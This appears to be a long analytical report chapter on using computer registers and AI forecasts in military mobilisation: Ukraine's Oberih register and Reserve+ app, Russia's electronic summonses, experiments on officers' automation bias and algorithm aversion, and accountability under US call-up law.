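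Even a low error rate adds up in a long document. Suppose 98 per cent of the statements a model writes are correct and the errors are independent. A briefing with 50 statements then has a 64 per cent chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). An officer can check a single figure against the database, but checking all 50 statements may take as long as writing the briefing. The errors are unlikely to be spread evenly. A model may summarise routine reports well but misread the report the planner most needs to understand, from the one battalion with an unusual problem.

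Probasco and colleagues are concerned about products that vendors present as all-purpose assistants, able to analyse intelligence, draft plans and send commands to a drone. A conversational tool encourages people to ask whatever they need to know next, including questions it has not been tested on. In a mobilisation, an officer who has received 20 correct answers about mechanics may then ask how many reservists will report if the railways stop. The tool will answer just as quickly and in the same confident prose, even if no data support the answer.

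## What has happened when computer registers were used to call people up?

Ukraine and Russia have each built a national electronic call-up register and used it during the war that began with Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. The registers mainly match records from different databases and apply fixed rules, which is not AI. For example, a man who receives a summons and does not report may go on a wanted list. *Apps at War* (Arnold, Roller and Zhyvogliad, 2026) quotes an expert who wants Ukraine to use such data for forecasting as well as accounting, but the functions it describes follow rules. The registers are still useful evidence of what can happen when a wartime state lets software act on its personnel records.

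### Ukraine's register and its phone app

Ukraine's parliament established the country's call-up register, Oberih (also spelled Oberig), in 2017, and officials brought it into use in stages from March 2022. It covers people aged roughly 17 to 60, mostly men but also women in certain professions such as medicine. Arnold and colleagues describe in detail how it works. The defence ministry cooperated with them, and they interviewed eight people, including ministry programme managers, so their account is well informed but relies heavily on people who built the system.

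Oberih draws on at least 14 other sources, including the registers of civil status, taxpayers and war veterans, the electronic health system, and databases on education and employment. Babel's *In Ukraine, the development of the register of conscripts "Oberih"* reports that the border guard service and the Pension Fund also supply data. RBC-Ukraine (2023) lists digitised face images and trips abroad among the register's contents. Officials want such detail partly because Ukrainian law has 35 grounds for deferring service. A man's status can depend on how many children he has, whether his wife has a disability or whether he is still a student.

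Reserve+ is a phone app that lets people see their own entry in Oberih and ask for corrections. The ministry launched it in May 2024, and about six million people had registered by the end of 2025.

Some changes of status require no visit or application. Oberih takes young men's details from the State Migration Service and registers them when they reach the right age. It also renews many deferments by rechecking the other databases. When a police officer scans the code on a man's electronic military document, the system rejects the document if his data are missing or out of date.

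The most serious status is "wanted". According to Profpressa, the ministry says people get it for failing to report after receiving a summons, not for updating their data in the app. At the start of 2026 the new defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said two million Ukrainians were wanted for evading mobilisation.

The rule for marking a man as wanted requires that he received the summons and did not report. Software would still mark some men who had done nothing wrong, even if it applied the rule correctly, because the register can be wrong about either fact. The summons may have gone to an old address, in which case the recruitment centre can close the case and correct the register, according to 24 Kanal (2026). Or the man may have reported and a clerk may have failed to record it.

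### How wrong entries get in

Many errors are made when people enter the data. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence acknowledges in *Automatic military registration* that some people stay on the military register long after they should have been removed, while others have registered but are not shown as registered in Oberih, the electronic database. The ministry blames the volume of work and human error, such as an operator failing to enter someone's identity number.

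The largest published figure, 700,000 conscripts removed from Ukraine's wanted list, is hard to interpret because nobody has published a breakdown of the reasons. Online.UA's *700k conscripts removed from wanted list in Ukraine* quotes Kateryna Chernohorenko, then a deputy defence minister, as saying that state registers contained many errors and that many servicemen had become "wanted" because nobody had digitised their data promptly. Not all 700,000 were listed by mistake, however. Under earlier rules, the authorities had only two months after a violation to impose a penalty, so some of these people may have broken the rules but not been penalised before the deadline.

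Smaller cases show the errors more clearly. The Land Forces Command confirmed that faulty data from 2021 had put women with no medical training on the register, according to dev.ua's *Women without medical education accidentally ended up on military registration*. The ministry also found 32 women whom one district recruitment centre had registered by mistake and who were shown as wanted in Reserve+. The ministry lifted that status, said nobody had been fined and promised to remove the women from the register by the end of April, Babel reported. razomua.media's *"Oberih" cannot delete records* (2026), a weaker source than the ministry's own statements, claims that the system cannot delete such entries unless the government changes a resolution.

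A head of human resources in Kyiv found her own entry in the register by accident, while reporting to the ministry which of her company's employees were liable for military service. Her entry contained somebody else's service record. The recruitment centre advised her to register to prove that she had not been registered, according to korabelov.info's *To prove that she hadn't been registered, the woman was advised* (2026), which relays a report by the broadcaster Suspilne.

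### Getting an entry corrected

The Reserve+ app makes some corrections much easier. *The Reserve+ app now allows users to track changes to their data*, from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, describes six new categories of request, which cover errors such as a misspelled name or a missing exemption for an essential worker. One category is for people who have resolved a violation but are still listed in the register as violators. The app also alerts users when they are added to or removed from the wanted list, so they can learn of a mistake before a police officer does.

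The app sends each request to a recruitment centre, and the entry changes only if staff there approve it. People may still have to go in person if Oberih has no data on them, if it holds conflicting records or if the correction would change whether the state can mobilise them. A man whom the register wrongly lists as liable for service may therefore have to argue his case at the office that can send him to the army.

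Many Ukrainians are afraid of enlistment offices. The human rights ombudsman received 6,127 complaints in 2025, many more than in earlier years, according to Arnold and colleagues. The most common subjects included unlawful detention at the offices, superficial medical examinations and violations in processing deferments. The total does not show how many complaints began with a wrong entry in the Oberih register.

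People can also go to court to have their records corrected. Reserve+ listed one man as both unfit for service and liable for it, while the recruitment centre insisted that his data were up to date. The Dnipropetrovsk District Administrative Court found that the centre had acted unlawfully and ordered it to correct the data, according to SUD.UA's *In Reserv+ a man was simultaneously listed as unfit for service* (2026). A simple rule could have flagged that contradiction without a court case. Software would have had more trouble detecting the error in the Kyiv woman's case, because a stranger's service record can be internally consistent.

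### Fewer visits and less room for bribery

The best evidence that digitisation helps comes from routine paperwork. By February 2026 more than 60 per cent of new deferment applications started in Reserve+, and Oberih had renewed about 90 per cent of granted deferments automatically. One interviewee told Arnold and colleagues that deferments had previously taken up 70 per cent of the recruitment centres' workload. Even if that figure is rough, the app has clearly spared people many trips and queues. It also let millions of people update their contact details within months, when doing so at office counters would have taken years.

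Central corrections can be fast too. The 700,000 people whose wanted status the ministry lifted only had to log in again to see the change. With paper files, clerks in hundreds of offices would have had to find and amend each card.

The evidence on bribery is weaker. Automatic renewal should reduce it, because an official who no longer decides whether to renew a student's deferment cannot demand a bribe for doing so. Chernohorenko claims that Reserve+ and Army+, a similar app for serving soldiers, saved 70 million hours and removed potential corruption risks worth billions of hryvnias. She ran the programme, so her claim is not independent, and the hryvnia figure does not measure bribes actually paid.

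Officials with access can still falsify entries. Prosecutors suspect a former department head at a recruitment centre in the Chernivtsi region of arranging false entries for 76 men over several months (Prosecutor General's Office of Ukraine, *In Bukovina, a former official of the RTCC and SP was informed*, 2026). The entries in Oberih listed the men as already mobilised, assigned to units or no longer on the register. In Kharkiv, prosecutors suspect an operator of altering the records of 29 men in July 2025 (*Made changes to the data of 29 men in the "Oberig" register*).

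The Kharkiv operator allegedly used her own electronic key. Oberih logs who made each change and when, which gives investigators evidence that a paper card would not. But the log helps only if somebody reads it, and it cannot show whether a new entry is true. A planner who counted the 76 men in Chernivtsi as already serving would have overstated the size of the army.

### When Reserve+ stops working

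Reserve+ had at least four reported outages between August and October 2026. On 3 August users could not log in or open their electronic military documents, and Izvestia Kyiv (2026) advised them to carry paper ones. Golovne v Ukraini (2026) reported another outage on 28 September, and KP.UA (2026) reported one of unknown cause on 15 October.

Interfax-Ukraine (2026) published the ministry's timeline of the 1 September outage. At about 3 a.m. the app's security certificate renewed automatically, and the existing version of the app could no longer connect. Developers began releasing a corrected version an hour later, but it reached Google's app store at 6.30 and Apple's at 7.46. So many people then logged in at once that they overloaded the system. Technicians dealt with the overload and restarted the login service at 10.02. Users still had trouble in the afternoon, and the ministry restored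 normal service only that evening.

American commanders overloaded their readiness computers in much the same way during the Proud Spirit exercise of 1980. In Ukraine the first fault was small and the developers fixed it quickly, but the fix set off the rush. A mobilisation order could cause a similar rush without any fault, since millions of people would want to check their status on the same morning.

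When the app fails, recruitment staff may still be able to use the Oberih register. That makes little difference to a man at a checkpoint if his only proof of deferment is on his phone. Glavcom (2026) reports that the ministry recommends downloading a PDF copy in advance.

Arnold and colleagues found no public report of a major or lasting compromise of Ukraine's core defence services, despite constant Russian attacks. However, a government at war has reasons to keep a successful attack secret. The publicly known tampering involves insiders. Besides the Chernivtsi and Kharkiv cases, prosecutors suspect a serviceman at a recruitment centre in the Chernihiv region of unauthorised interference, according to *In the Chernihiv region, the RTC and JV military personnel reported suspicion*.

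### Russia's paper mobilisation of 2022

When Russia mobilised in September 2022, its enlistment offices kept conscripts' personal records only on paper. They also had some disconnected lists and partial databases that nobody had updated for years, the human rights campaigner Sergey Krivenko told Novaya Gazeta Europe (2022). Offices working from such records summoned some men who should have been exempt. Within weeks, hundreds of thousands of people, mainly men of military age, left the country, according to Sibir.Realii (2026), a Siberian news service of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty.

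Old records result in call-ups for people who cannot serve, such as a man whose card omits his heart disease, and miss people who can serve but have changed address. No reliable national count of either kind of mistake exists, so nobody can calculate how much the electronic register has improved on the paper files.

The government responded with a law in April 2023 that provided for a single register and electronic summonses. The law took a long time to put into practice. In September 2024, the register's website was in test mode in three regions (Aksyutina, 2024, *Russia launches electronic summons registry in test mode*). The test notice disappeared in May 2025, and by the end of October one lawyer had recorded electronic summonses in 20 regions.

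To clean its data, Ukraine asked people to update their details on a phone. Russian offices have instead been summoning men who are already on the register "to clarify data", and warning them of penalties for staying away. A man from Khabarovsk, who had held a military ID for ten years and had never served because of poor eyesight, told Sibir.Realii that staff asked about his education, job, taxes and children, and then advertised an army contract to him. Another man left with an order in his military ID to report within a day if the state declared a mobilisation.

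### When a Russian summons counts as served

Officials used to hand a summons to the recipient, or to certain other people such as an adult relative at home, and collect a signature. An electronic summons needs no signature. According to Pronedra (2026), it counts as served when it appears in the person's official online account or, if no other method of delivery has worked, seven days after the office posts it in the register.

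Suppose an office posts a summons on 10 November to a man who is subject to conscription:

| Date | What follows |
|---|---|
| 10 November | He may not leave Russia |
| 17 November at the latest | The summons counts as served, even if he has not read it |
| 10 December at the latest | He must report on the date in the summons |
| 20 days after that date | If he has not reported and has no valid reason, he faces further restrictions |

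The travel ban can therefore begin a week before the summons counts as served. The later restrictions prevent him from driving, taking out a loan, or registering a business, vehicle or property, according to *Delivery of conscription summonses*, a report by the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA). He also cannot register as self-employed.

The later restrictions are only partly automatic. The register generates a decision, which takes effect when the head of the enlistment office signs it electronically, according to Klerk (2026), a Russian business website that relays advice from rights groups. The signature adds little protection if the official checks only the register entry that produced the decision.

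A 24-year-old reservist from Russia's Rostov region answered a summons in November 2025, and staff put a mobilisation order in his military ID. The register still recorded that he "did not appear", so his enlistment office restricted his right to travel. Border officers stopped him when he tried to fly abroad. He had seen no notice of the ban in the register beforehand. Rights groups say the law does not provide for an automatic travel ban on reservists. The case comes from the rights project Idite Lesom, via The Moscow Times and UNN (2026), a Ukrainian news agency.

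The opposite error also occurs. Idite Lesom told Klerk about a reservist who was notified of restrictions although the responsible commission had never decided to impose them, and his driving licence was still valid.

### How far the system works in late 2026

Enforcement is patchy but growing. In July 2026 Artem Klyga, a lawyer with the Movement of Conscientious Objectors, told Sibir.Realii that he was seeing five to seven travel bans a month, compared with almost none a year earlier. He thought agencies such as the border service and the tax authority were not yet exchanging data properly. One conscript under restrictions still registered as self-employed and kept driving a taxi.

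Between 18 and 31 August, 73 conscripts who had tried to leave Russia contacted the rights group Idite Lesom. Border officers had stopped 23 of them, nearly a third, but men who contact a rights group are not a random sample of those who try to leave. On the morning of 30 November, the Movement of Conscientious Objectors received dozens of calls from several regions about new restrictions. Some callers had missed appointments as far back as January, which suggests offices were working through a backlog.

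By October, at least 15 Russian estate agencies were asking clients for extracts from the register, according to UA.News (2026), citing the Russian outlet Verstka. The agencies feared that the land registry would block a sale if either party had ignored a summons. A man wrongly recorded as not appearing could now lose out on a flat even if no official acted on the entry.

People can appeal through Gosuslugi, the state services portal, and in some cases in court. Klerk reports that lifting the restrictions can take one or two weeks. A conscript may have to report in person, and Klyga warns that he risks an immediate call-up if he goes unprepared. Sending a representative to the enlistment office has become harder. Notaries in the Krasnoyarsk region refused to certify the powers of attorney, and there were similar reports from Moscow and the Samara region, according to The Insider (2026).

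### Small error rates and millions of people

The share of Reserve+'s six million users whose status is wrong is unknown, but an error rate of 0.5 per cent would affect 30,000 people. If each needed half an hour with an official, the corrections would take 15,000 working hours in wartime. At this scale, a register can be right about nearly everybody and still produce more disputes than its staff can handle.

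Computer registers also make it easier for one error to affect many people at once. A clerk who misreads a paper card harms one person, but if a university's enrolment data failed to reach Oberih, the system could stop renewing deferments for all the university's male students on the same night. A single correction could also cover all of them, provided that somebody noticed the common cause and did not handle each student's complaint separately.

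The cases provide little evidence of how accurate a predictive model would be, because neither register's rules predict who will report or pass a medical. They also do not show how often officials accept a computer's output without checking it. Staff at the Rostov reservist's office may have trusted the register too much, or they may have known about the error and not cared.

A forecast would be harder to contest. The reservist could point to the order in his military ID as evidence that he had reported. If a model gave him a 70 per cent chance of failing to report next time, he would have no document to disprove it.

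## Do officers rely too much on automated advice?

Experiments can measure how often people accept a computer's mistakes, because the researchers know which advice is wrong. This could not be measured from the call-up registers. The experiments with military personnel are mostly about identifying or attacking targets, so they are only indirect evidence about readiness work. They do not show officers following AI blindly, and some found the opposite tendency.

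Trusting automated systems too much and trusting them too little have both contributed to deaths. In 2003, two accidents with the Patriot air-defence missile killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) blames the accidents partly on faults in the missile's automated tracking and identification, and partly on an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. Both cases involved older automated systems rather than modern AI.

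### The West Point experiment

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues surveyed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same experiment in 2022. All 702 were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from its wing taper, wing tips and tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which they had only 7 or 10 seconds and could not see every feature clearly. After answering, they usually received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right. They also told participants either that the source had "undergone extensive testing and training" or that it was still in testing.

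The main comparison covers AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check it.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Adjusted estimate of following wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did, but the two groups rejected correct advice about equally often.

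The 3.9 and 8.3 per cent figures describe much the same behaviour with different denominators. The 3.9 per cent is based on 516 trials, which appear to include those in which the AI was right and the cadets had no wrong advice to follow. If the AI was wrong in half of the trials, the cadets followed wrong advice in 20 out of 258, or 7.8 per cent. The adjusted estimates, including the 8.3 per cent, use only the trials with wrong advice, 870 across both groups, and allow for differences in age, sex, practice scores, AI background and attitudes to AI. They are the better guide to what happens when the software is wrong. The margins of error are fairly wide, at 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public.

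The 44.4 per cent is harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues write that they selected trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But the 516 trials almost exactly match the number of easier rounds in which cadets would have received any AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44 per cent ≈ 519). If the count includes every such round, it would treat a cadet as having rejected correct advice when the cadet correctly called an aircraft friendly, saw that the AI agreed and kept the answer.

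This could change the result a lot. Suppose the AI was right in 258 trials and the cadets' first answers were right 77 per cent of the time, as in the practice rounds. The AI's advice would then have matched their first answers in about 199 trials and differed from them in about 59. Only about 30 of the 229 apparent rejections would be real. Algorithm aversion would still have caused more errors than automation bias, but by 30 to 20 rather than 229 to 20. The 77 per cent is a guess, since the timed rounds were harder than the practice rounds. Kahn and colleagues also caution that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from the cadets' confidence in their first answers.

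### Did military training make the difference?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' education may have helped them, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, against 52 per cent for the public, which is barely better than chance. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap between the groups remains after adjusting for practice scores, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill.

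The cadets were also more likely to be men (72 per cent, against 43 per cent of the public sample) and knew much more about AI. The surveys were three years apart, and AI tools became far more common in that time. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little because recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology. Their argument is reasonable for the task, but less so for people's willingness to take an algorithm's advice.

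The participants were also cadets rather than commanders. They were about 22 years old and taking an introductory course in international relations, and the 45 per cent who completed the survey earned a tiny bonus towards their marks. Nobody knows whether a colonel with 20 years of experience would follow wrong advice more or less often.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers told them the source had been extensively tested. Whether the source was an AI or a human made little difference. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The cadets responded sensibly to the description, but the researchers had randomised the recommendations, so the "tested" source was no more accurate than the other. A readiness tool that its developers had tested extensively on peacetime data could truthfully be described the same way in a mobilisation,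 when those tests would be a much weaker guide to its accuracy.

### Does knowing more about AI help?

The West Point design came from Horowitz and Kahn's earlier experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Britain, Russia, China and Japan. The samples were representative, except that those in Russia and China covered only people in cities. Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's AI background by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience, then measured how often people changed their answers after receiving advice.

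People with the least AI background had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On this view, a short introduction to AI could make an officer more prone to automation bias than no introduction.

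The curve is weaker evidence of over-reliance than it looks, because people who change a wrong answer on good advice are using the tool as intended. Horowitz and Kahn also looked at accuracy among people who had done badly in practice. As AI background increased, the share of this group's relevant switches that replaced a wrong answer with a right one rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent. This suggests that knowing more about AI helped them, at least when they were unsure of themselves.

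The West Point analysis found no effect of AI background on whether people followed wrong advice. But it tested only whether following wrong advice rose or fell steadily with AI background, so it could have missed a rise followed by a fall.

Self-confidence mattered too. People who had got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice about 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who had got every round wrong. This is mostly sensible, but it could be a problem in a mobilisation, when an experienced planner may be confident for reasons that no longer apply.

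Telling people that the AI had been extensively tested made them more likely to follow its advice, but the effect was much smaller among those whose trust in AI was average or below. An army that publishes its software's test results may therefore fail to persuade the officers most likely to reject good advice.

### What senior officers say they trust

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed officers much closer in rank to the people who would advise on a mobilisation. The survey took place in October 2023 at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from which the armed forces draw many of their future generals and admirals. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology that the Army was using in a large war and rated their trust in it. The descriptions varied at random in nine respects, including the technology's precision, how much control people kept and how many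 civilians died.

On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise technology and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when people and the AI shared control and 0.59 when the AI was fully autonomous. Trust was also lower than under shared control when people operated the technology manually, so it did not simply rise with human control. Average trust fell to 0.47 when civilian deaths were highest. International regulation raised trust compared with no regulation, though not significantly more than American regulation did. One officer wrote that they would never fully trust AI, "no matter how good it is."

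These officers did not trust every AI system, but the survey cannot show whether they trusted any of them too much. Measuring that would require a task with right and wrong answers, like the one at West Point. Lushenko notes that the survey did not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis. He relates the results to strategic decisions, but the officers were rating a technology that the Army used in a war. An officer who says she trusts precise AI might still, if she has time, call a battalion before accepting a forecast about it.

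### When soldiers prefer human advice

The largest military experiment found aversion to AI advice rather than over-reliance on it. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real AI targeting system and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI. The difference was largest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

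Shereshevsky warns against relying too heavily on a single study. The study also found a preference for human sources, which counts as algorithm aversion only if the AI's recommendations were worth following.

The result seems to conflict with press reports about Lavender, an AI system that Israel used to identify targets in Gaza. These reports suggested that many operators approved Lavender's recommendations in as little as 20 seconds, according to a passage from the study that a reader quoted on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). The reader wondered whether the participants had been more careful because they knew researchers were studying them. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

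If so, individual officers' attitudes may matter less than their orders. A planner who distrusts a readiness forecast will still use it if her headquarters tells her to consider only battalions the software marks green. Kahn and colleagues would attribute the resulting mistakes to the senior officers who wrote the rule rather than to automation bias in the planner. An experiment on individuals cannot detect this kind of over-reliance.

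### How an accurate tool can make people careless

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with automation that was constantly highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. A likely explanation is that occasional failures keep people alert, whereas they stop checking a tool after a long run of correct answers.

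Let a be the tool's accuracy and v the chance that the user catches a wrong output. The number of errors that get through in N outputs is

N × (1 − a) × (1 − v).

A tool that is 90 per cent accurate makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 forecasts. If planners catch 80 per cent of them, 20 get through. If a better version is 96 per cent accurate, but planners trust it more and catch only 20 per cent of its mistakes, it makes 40 mistakes and 32 get through. At 99 per cent accuracy, with planners just as careless, only 8 would get through. Greater accuracy can therefore increase the number of mistakes that reach a decision, but only if planners' vigilance falls enough to outweigh it.

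Checking less is sometimes sensible rather than a sign of bias. Suppose it takes 30 minutes to check a forecast, and a wrong one causes 10 hours of extra work. If 1 per cent of forecasts are wrong, a check that catches every error saves an average of 6 minutes, so it is not worth the 30 minutes. In a mobilisation, the same mistake might create 200 hours of extra work, and checking would save an average of two hours. The forecasts may also be wrong more often because conditions have changed. Planners who had sensibly stopped checking in peacetime would have to start again when they were busiest.

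Neither aircraft experiment tested this effect. The advice was right only about half the time, and participants had only ten rounds, so they had no chance to get used to a reliable tool. Officers using a readiness model that had forecast well for five years would be in conditions much closer to those in which Lyell and Coiera found more errors.

### From aircraft to readiness forecasts

People may resist wrong advice more easily when they can see that it is wrong. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 Australian trainee officers video clips of a person who might be carrying a weapon or something harmless, such as a camera or phone. The trainees had to decide whether to shoot. Some clips had labels that imitated those of an AI, and some of these labels were wrong. The labels, whether correct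 or not, made no detectable difference to the trainees' decisions, apparently because the trainees trusted their own eyes. With only 81 participants, the study could have missed a small effect.

A planner can check some of the data behind a forecast that 45 of the transport battalion's specialists will be deployable in 30 days, for instance by asking the battalion whether its mechanics' certificates are valid. But nobody can check the forecast itself until the call-up. The harder aircraft rounds posed a similar problem, because some of them hid one feature completely. Kahn and colleagues left these rounds out of their main analysis because participants could not always verify the advice. In the nine-country experiment, people changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. This modest increase suggests that people rely more on advice when they cannot judge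 for themselves.

The aircraft experiments also did not test what happens when software fails to raise an alarm, because every participant who could change an answer had first received a recommendation. A planner who sees a green square for a battalion may never open its file. The cadets' low rate of following wrong advice does not show whether they would have opened it.

Mobilisation staffs usually have more time than the cadets' 7 or 10 seconds, which should help, but they also have more to check. If it takes 20 minutes to check one unit's forecast, 300 units would take 100 hours, or 20 hours each for a staff of five. The staff would have to choose which forecasts to check, and would probably use the software's own warnings to choose them.

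A forecast may also pass through several people before it reaches a commander, whereas each participant in the aircraft experiments worked alone. A second officer might notice a mistake that the first had missed. But if a planner writes "three battalions will be available", the commander may think this is the planner's own judgement rather than the software's output. The Israeli participants were more cautious about AI because they knew where the information came from, and a commander who does not know this will not have the same reason to be cautious.

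Algorithm aversion matters just as much in this work. The cadets had no personal interest in whether an aircraft was friendly, but a commander may have a strong interest in rejecting a forecast that the battalion will fall to C-3. If the forecast is right and the commander persuades the planners to ignore it, the battalion arrives at the port without enough mechanics, as it would if they had believed a false forecast of C-2. Research cited by Kahn and colleagues shows that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcome is the same. A planner may therefore find it safer to ignore a warning than to act on one that could be false.

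Whether planners do more harm by following software too often or by overruling it too often depends on how good the software is compared with them. Suppose planners and a model disagree about whether each of 100 battalions will be ready, and in peacetime the model is right about 70 of them. Always following the model would cause 30 mistakes, and always overruling it would cause 70. In a mobilisation, the model might be right about only 40, so always following it would cause 60 mistakes and always overruling it would cause 40. Planners could not tell at the start of a mobilisation which policy was better.

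## Who is accountable for a mobilisation decision that a model has shaped?

When planners follow a forecast that turns out to be wrong, or overrule one that was right, somebody has to answer for the result, and several kinds of responsibility are involved. Legal authority is the power to order people onto active duty. Command responsibility, in everyday military use, means that commanders answer for whatever their command does or fails to do. (In international law, the phrase means a commander's criminal liability for war crimes by subordinates, which is unrelated to a mistaken call-up.) Clerks, unit commanders and data managers are responsible for accurate records. Developers, and the officials who accept their work, are responsible for the software.

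American law defines who has the authority to order a mobilisation, but it is vague about the use of software in that decision. Congress wrote most of the mobilisation laws long before anyone proposed using predictive models, and governments have written many of their rules on military AI with weapons in mind. No court or public inquiry appears to have assigned blame for a mobilisation that AI influenced, so only a hypothetical case can show how the rules would apply.

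### Who may call up American reservists?

Congressional Research Service's *Reserve Component Personnel Issues* (2026) lists the five powers that the government generally uses to call up reservists for military operations.

| Power | Who can use it | Most people at one time | Longest service | Role of Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mobilisation | Service secretaries, in a war or national emergency | No limit | The war or emergency plus six months | Must declare the war or emergency |
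| Partial mobilisation | Service secretaries, once the president declares a national emergency | 1,000,000 | 24 months | No approval needed |
| Presidential call-up | The president | 200,000 | 365 days | Gets a written report within 24 hours |
| Preplanned call-up | Service secretaries | 60,000 | 365 days | Sees the mission and cost in the budget papers |
| Disaster call-up (excludes the National Guard) | Secretary of Defense, when a governor asks for help | No limit | 120 days | No approval needed |

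Presidents have tended to set a ceiling and leave the choice of units to others. In March 2020 President Trump made partial mobilisation available for the pandemic. His order, which the U.S. Code reprints, allowed up to a million people on active duty at once and left the Secretary of Defense to judge which units were necessary. In July 2023 President Biden used the presidential call-up for operations in Europe and set a limit of 3,000 people. A readiness model would probably have most influence below the president, where officials choose units within that limit.

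Some legal tests also depend on facts that a model might estimate. Under the U.S. Code, a service secretary may call up retired reservists in a full mobilisation only after determining that too few qualified reservists are "readily available". Suppose the Army needs 2,000 mechanics and has 2,100, but the software counts only 1,900 as deployable. The Secretary would find a shortage in good faith and recall retired people whom the law was meant to spare.

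In a partial mobilisation or a presidential call-up, officials must consider each person's previous service, family responsibilities and any civilian job that the nation's health or safety depends on. For a presidential call-up, the U.S. Code also requires them to consider how often the person has already had to serve. An optimiser designed to find the fastest route to the port will leave out these factors unless its developers include them. If they do, they have to decide, for example, how many days' delay to accept to avoid calling up a reservist with three children. The law leaves the detailed policy to the Secretary of Defense and does not address whether software may weigh these factors.

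These five powers are among the nearly 30 legal bases for reserve duty that Congress has created, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reserve Component Duty Statuses* (2026). The legal basis affects how long people serve and what they receive. Bills in both houses would merge the bases into four categories, but they were still proposals in August 2026. Merging them would make it easier for a reservist to work out which power an official had used, but it would not make anyone responsible for a forecast.

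### What does Congress find out?

The Secretary of Defense must send Congress a written readiness report after the second and fourth quarters of each year, and brief Congress after the first and third. The U.S. Code requires each report to describe every readiness problem, its causes and the plan for dealing with it. The Secretary does not have to identify which figures came from a model, so a forecast could appear beside ordinary counts without being labelled as one.

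Congress has also dropped several requirements that would have helped it find out why a call-up went wrong. From 1973 to 2003, the president had to report every six months on why each unit called up under partial mobilisation was needed and how well it had performed. In 2018 Congress required a regular readiness review to check that the data were current and accurate. In December 2019 it replaced that review with one whose legal description does not mention such a check. Since 2024, as the first section explained, legislators have been told how many grades commanders changed, but not why.

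Some of these reports may have taken a lot of staff time for little benefit, and the Pentagon can check its data without a specific legal duty to do so. The U.S. Code still requires the Secretary of Defense to maintain a system that measures readiness in an "objective, accurate, and timely manner". But that duty is general and falls on one very senior official, and a legislator investigating a wrong activation would have fewer documents to start from than in 2002.

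### One wrong activation

Suppose the president has declared a national emergency and made partial mobilisation available. The map shows the transport battalion as green, with an 85 per cent chance of being at C-2, because nobody has recorded that four mechanics' certificates have lapsed. The planner recommends the battalion, a general approves the plan, and an official acting for the Secretary of the Army signs the order. The battalion reaches the port with 43 qualified specialists, which makes it C-3, and cannot do the job. About 500 people have left their homes and work, while a fully staffed battalion in the next state has stayed behind.

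Everybody involved has a reasonable defence:

| Person | What they did | What they could truthfully say |
|---|---|---|
| Personnel clerk | Had not entered the lapsed certificates | There was a three-week backlog |
| Battalion commander | Signed the readiness report | The report matched the records, and nobody showed me the forecast |
| Developers | Built a model that treats the records as correct | The contract did not ask us to measure errors in the records |
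| Official who designed the map | Made units green below a 20 per cent risk | I chose that boundary for peacetime planning |
| Planner | Recommended a green battalion | Headquarters told us to use green battalions |
| General | Approved the plan within an hour | My staff had prepared it, and nothing in it looked wrong |
| Army official | Signed the order | The president had authorised the call-up, and the general asked for this unit |

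The order was probably lawful. Partial mobilisation requires a national emergency and is limited in numbers and time, but the estimate behind the choice of unit does not have to be right. The general who approved the plan is also clearly accountable for choosing the battalion.

Responsibility for the records is less clear. When a unit's overall readiness changes, the law requires the reporting system to show it within 24 hours of the event that caused it. The lapsed certificates took the battalion from C-2 to C-3, so the three-week delay far exceeded the limit. The Secretary of Defense is legally responsible for making the system meet this deadline, but knows nothing about the battalion's personnel office. In practice an investigator would probably blame the clerk or the battalion commander, even if the real cause was that the office had two people doing the work of five.

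The largest gap in accountability is that nobody signed for the 85 per cent forecast. The battalion commander signed for the figures that went into the model, and the general signed for the decision. The developers, the official who accepted the software and the designer of the map each made a choice that affected the forecast, perhaps years apart. If the Pentagon had named one person to certify that the model was fit for use in a mobilisation, that person would have had to ask how often records like the battalion's are wrong.

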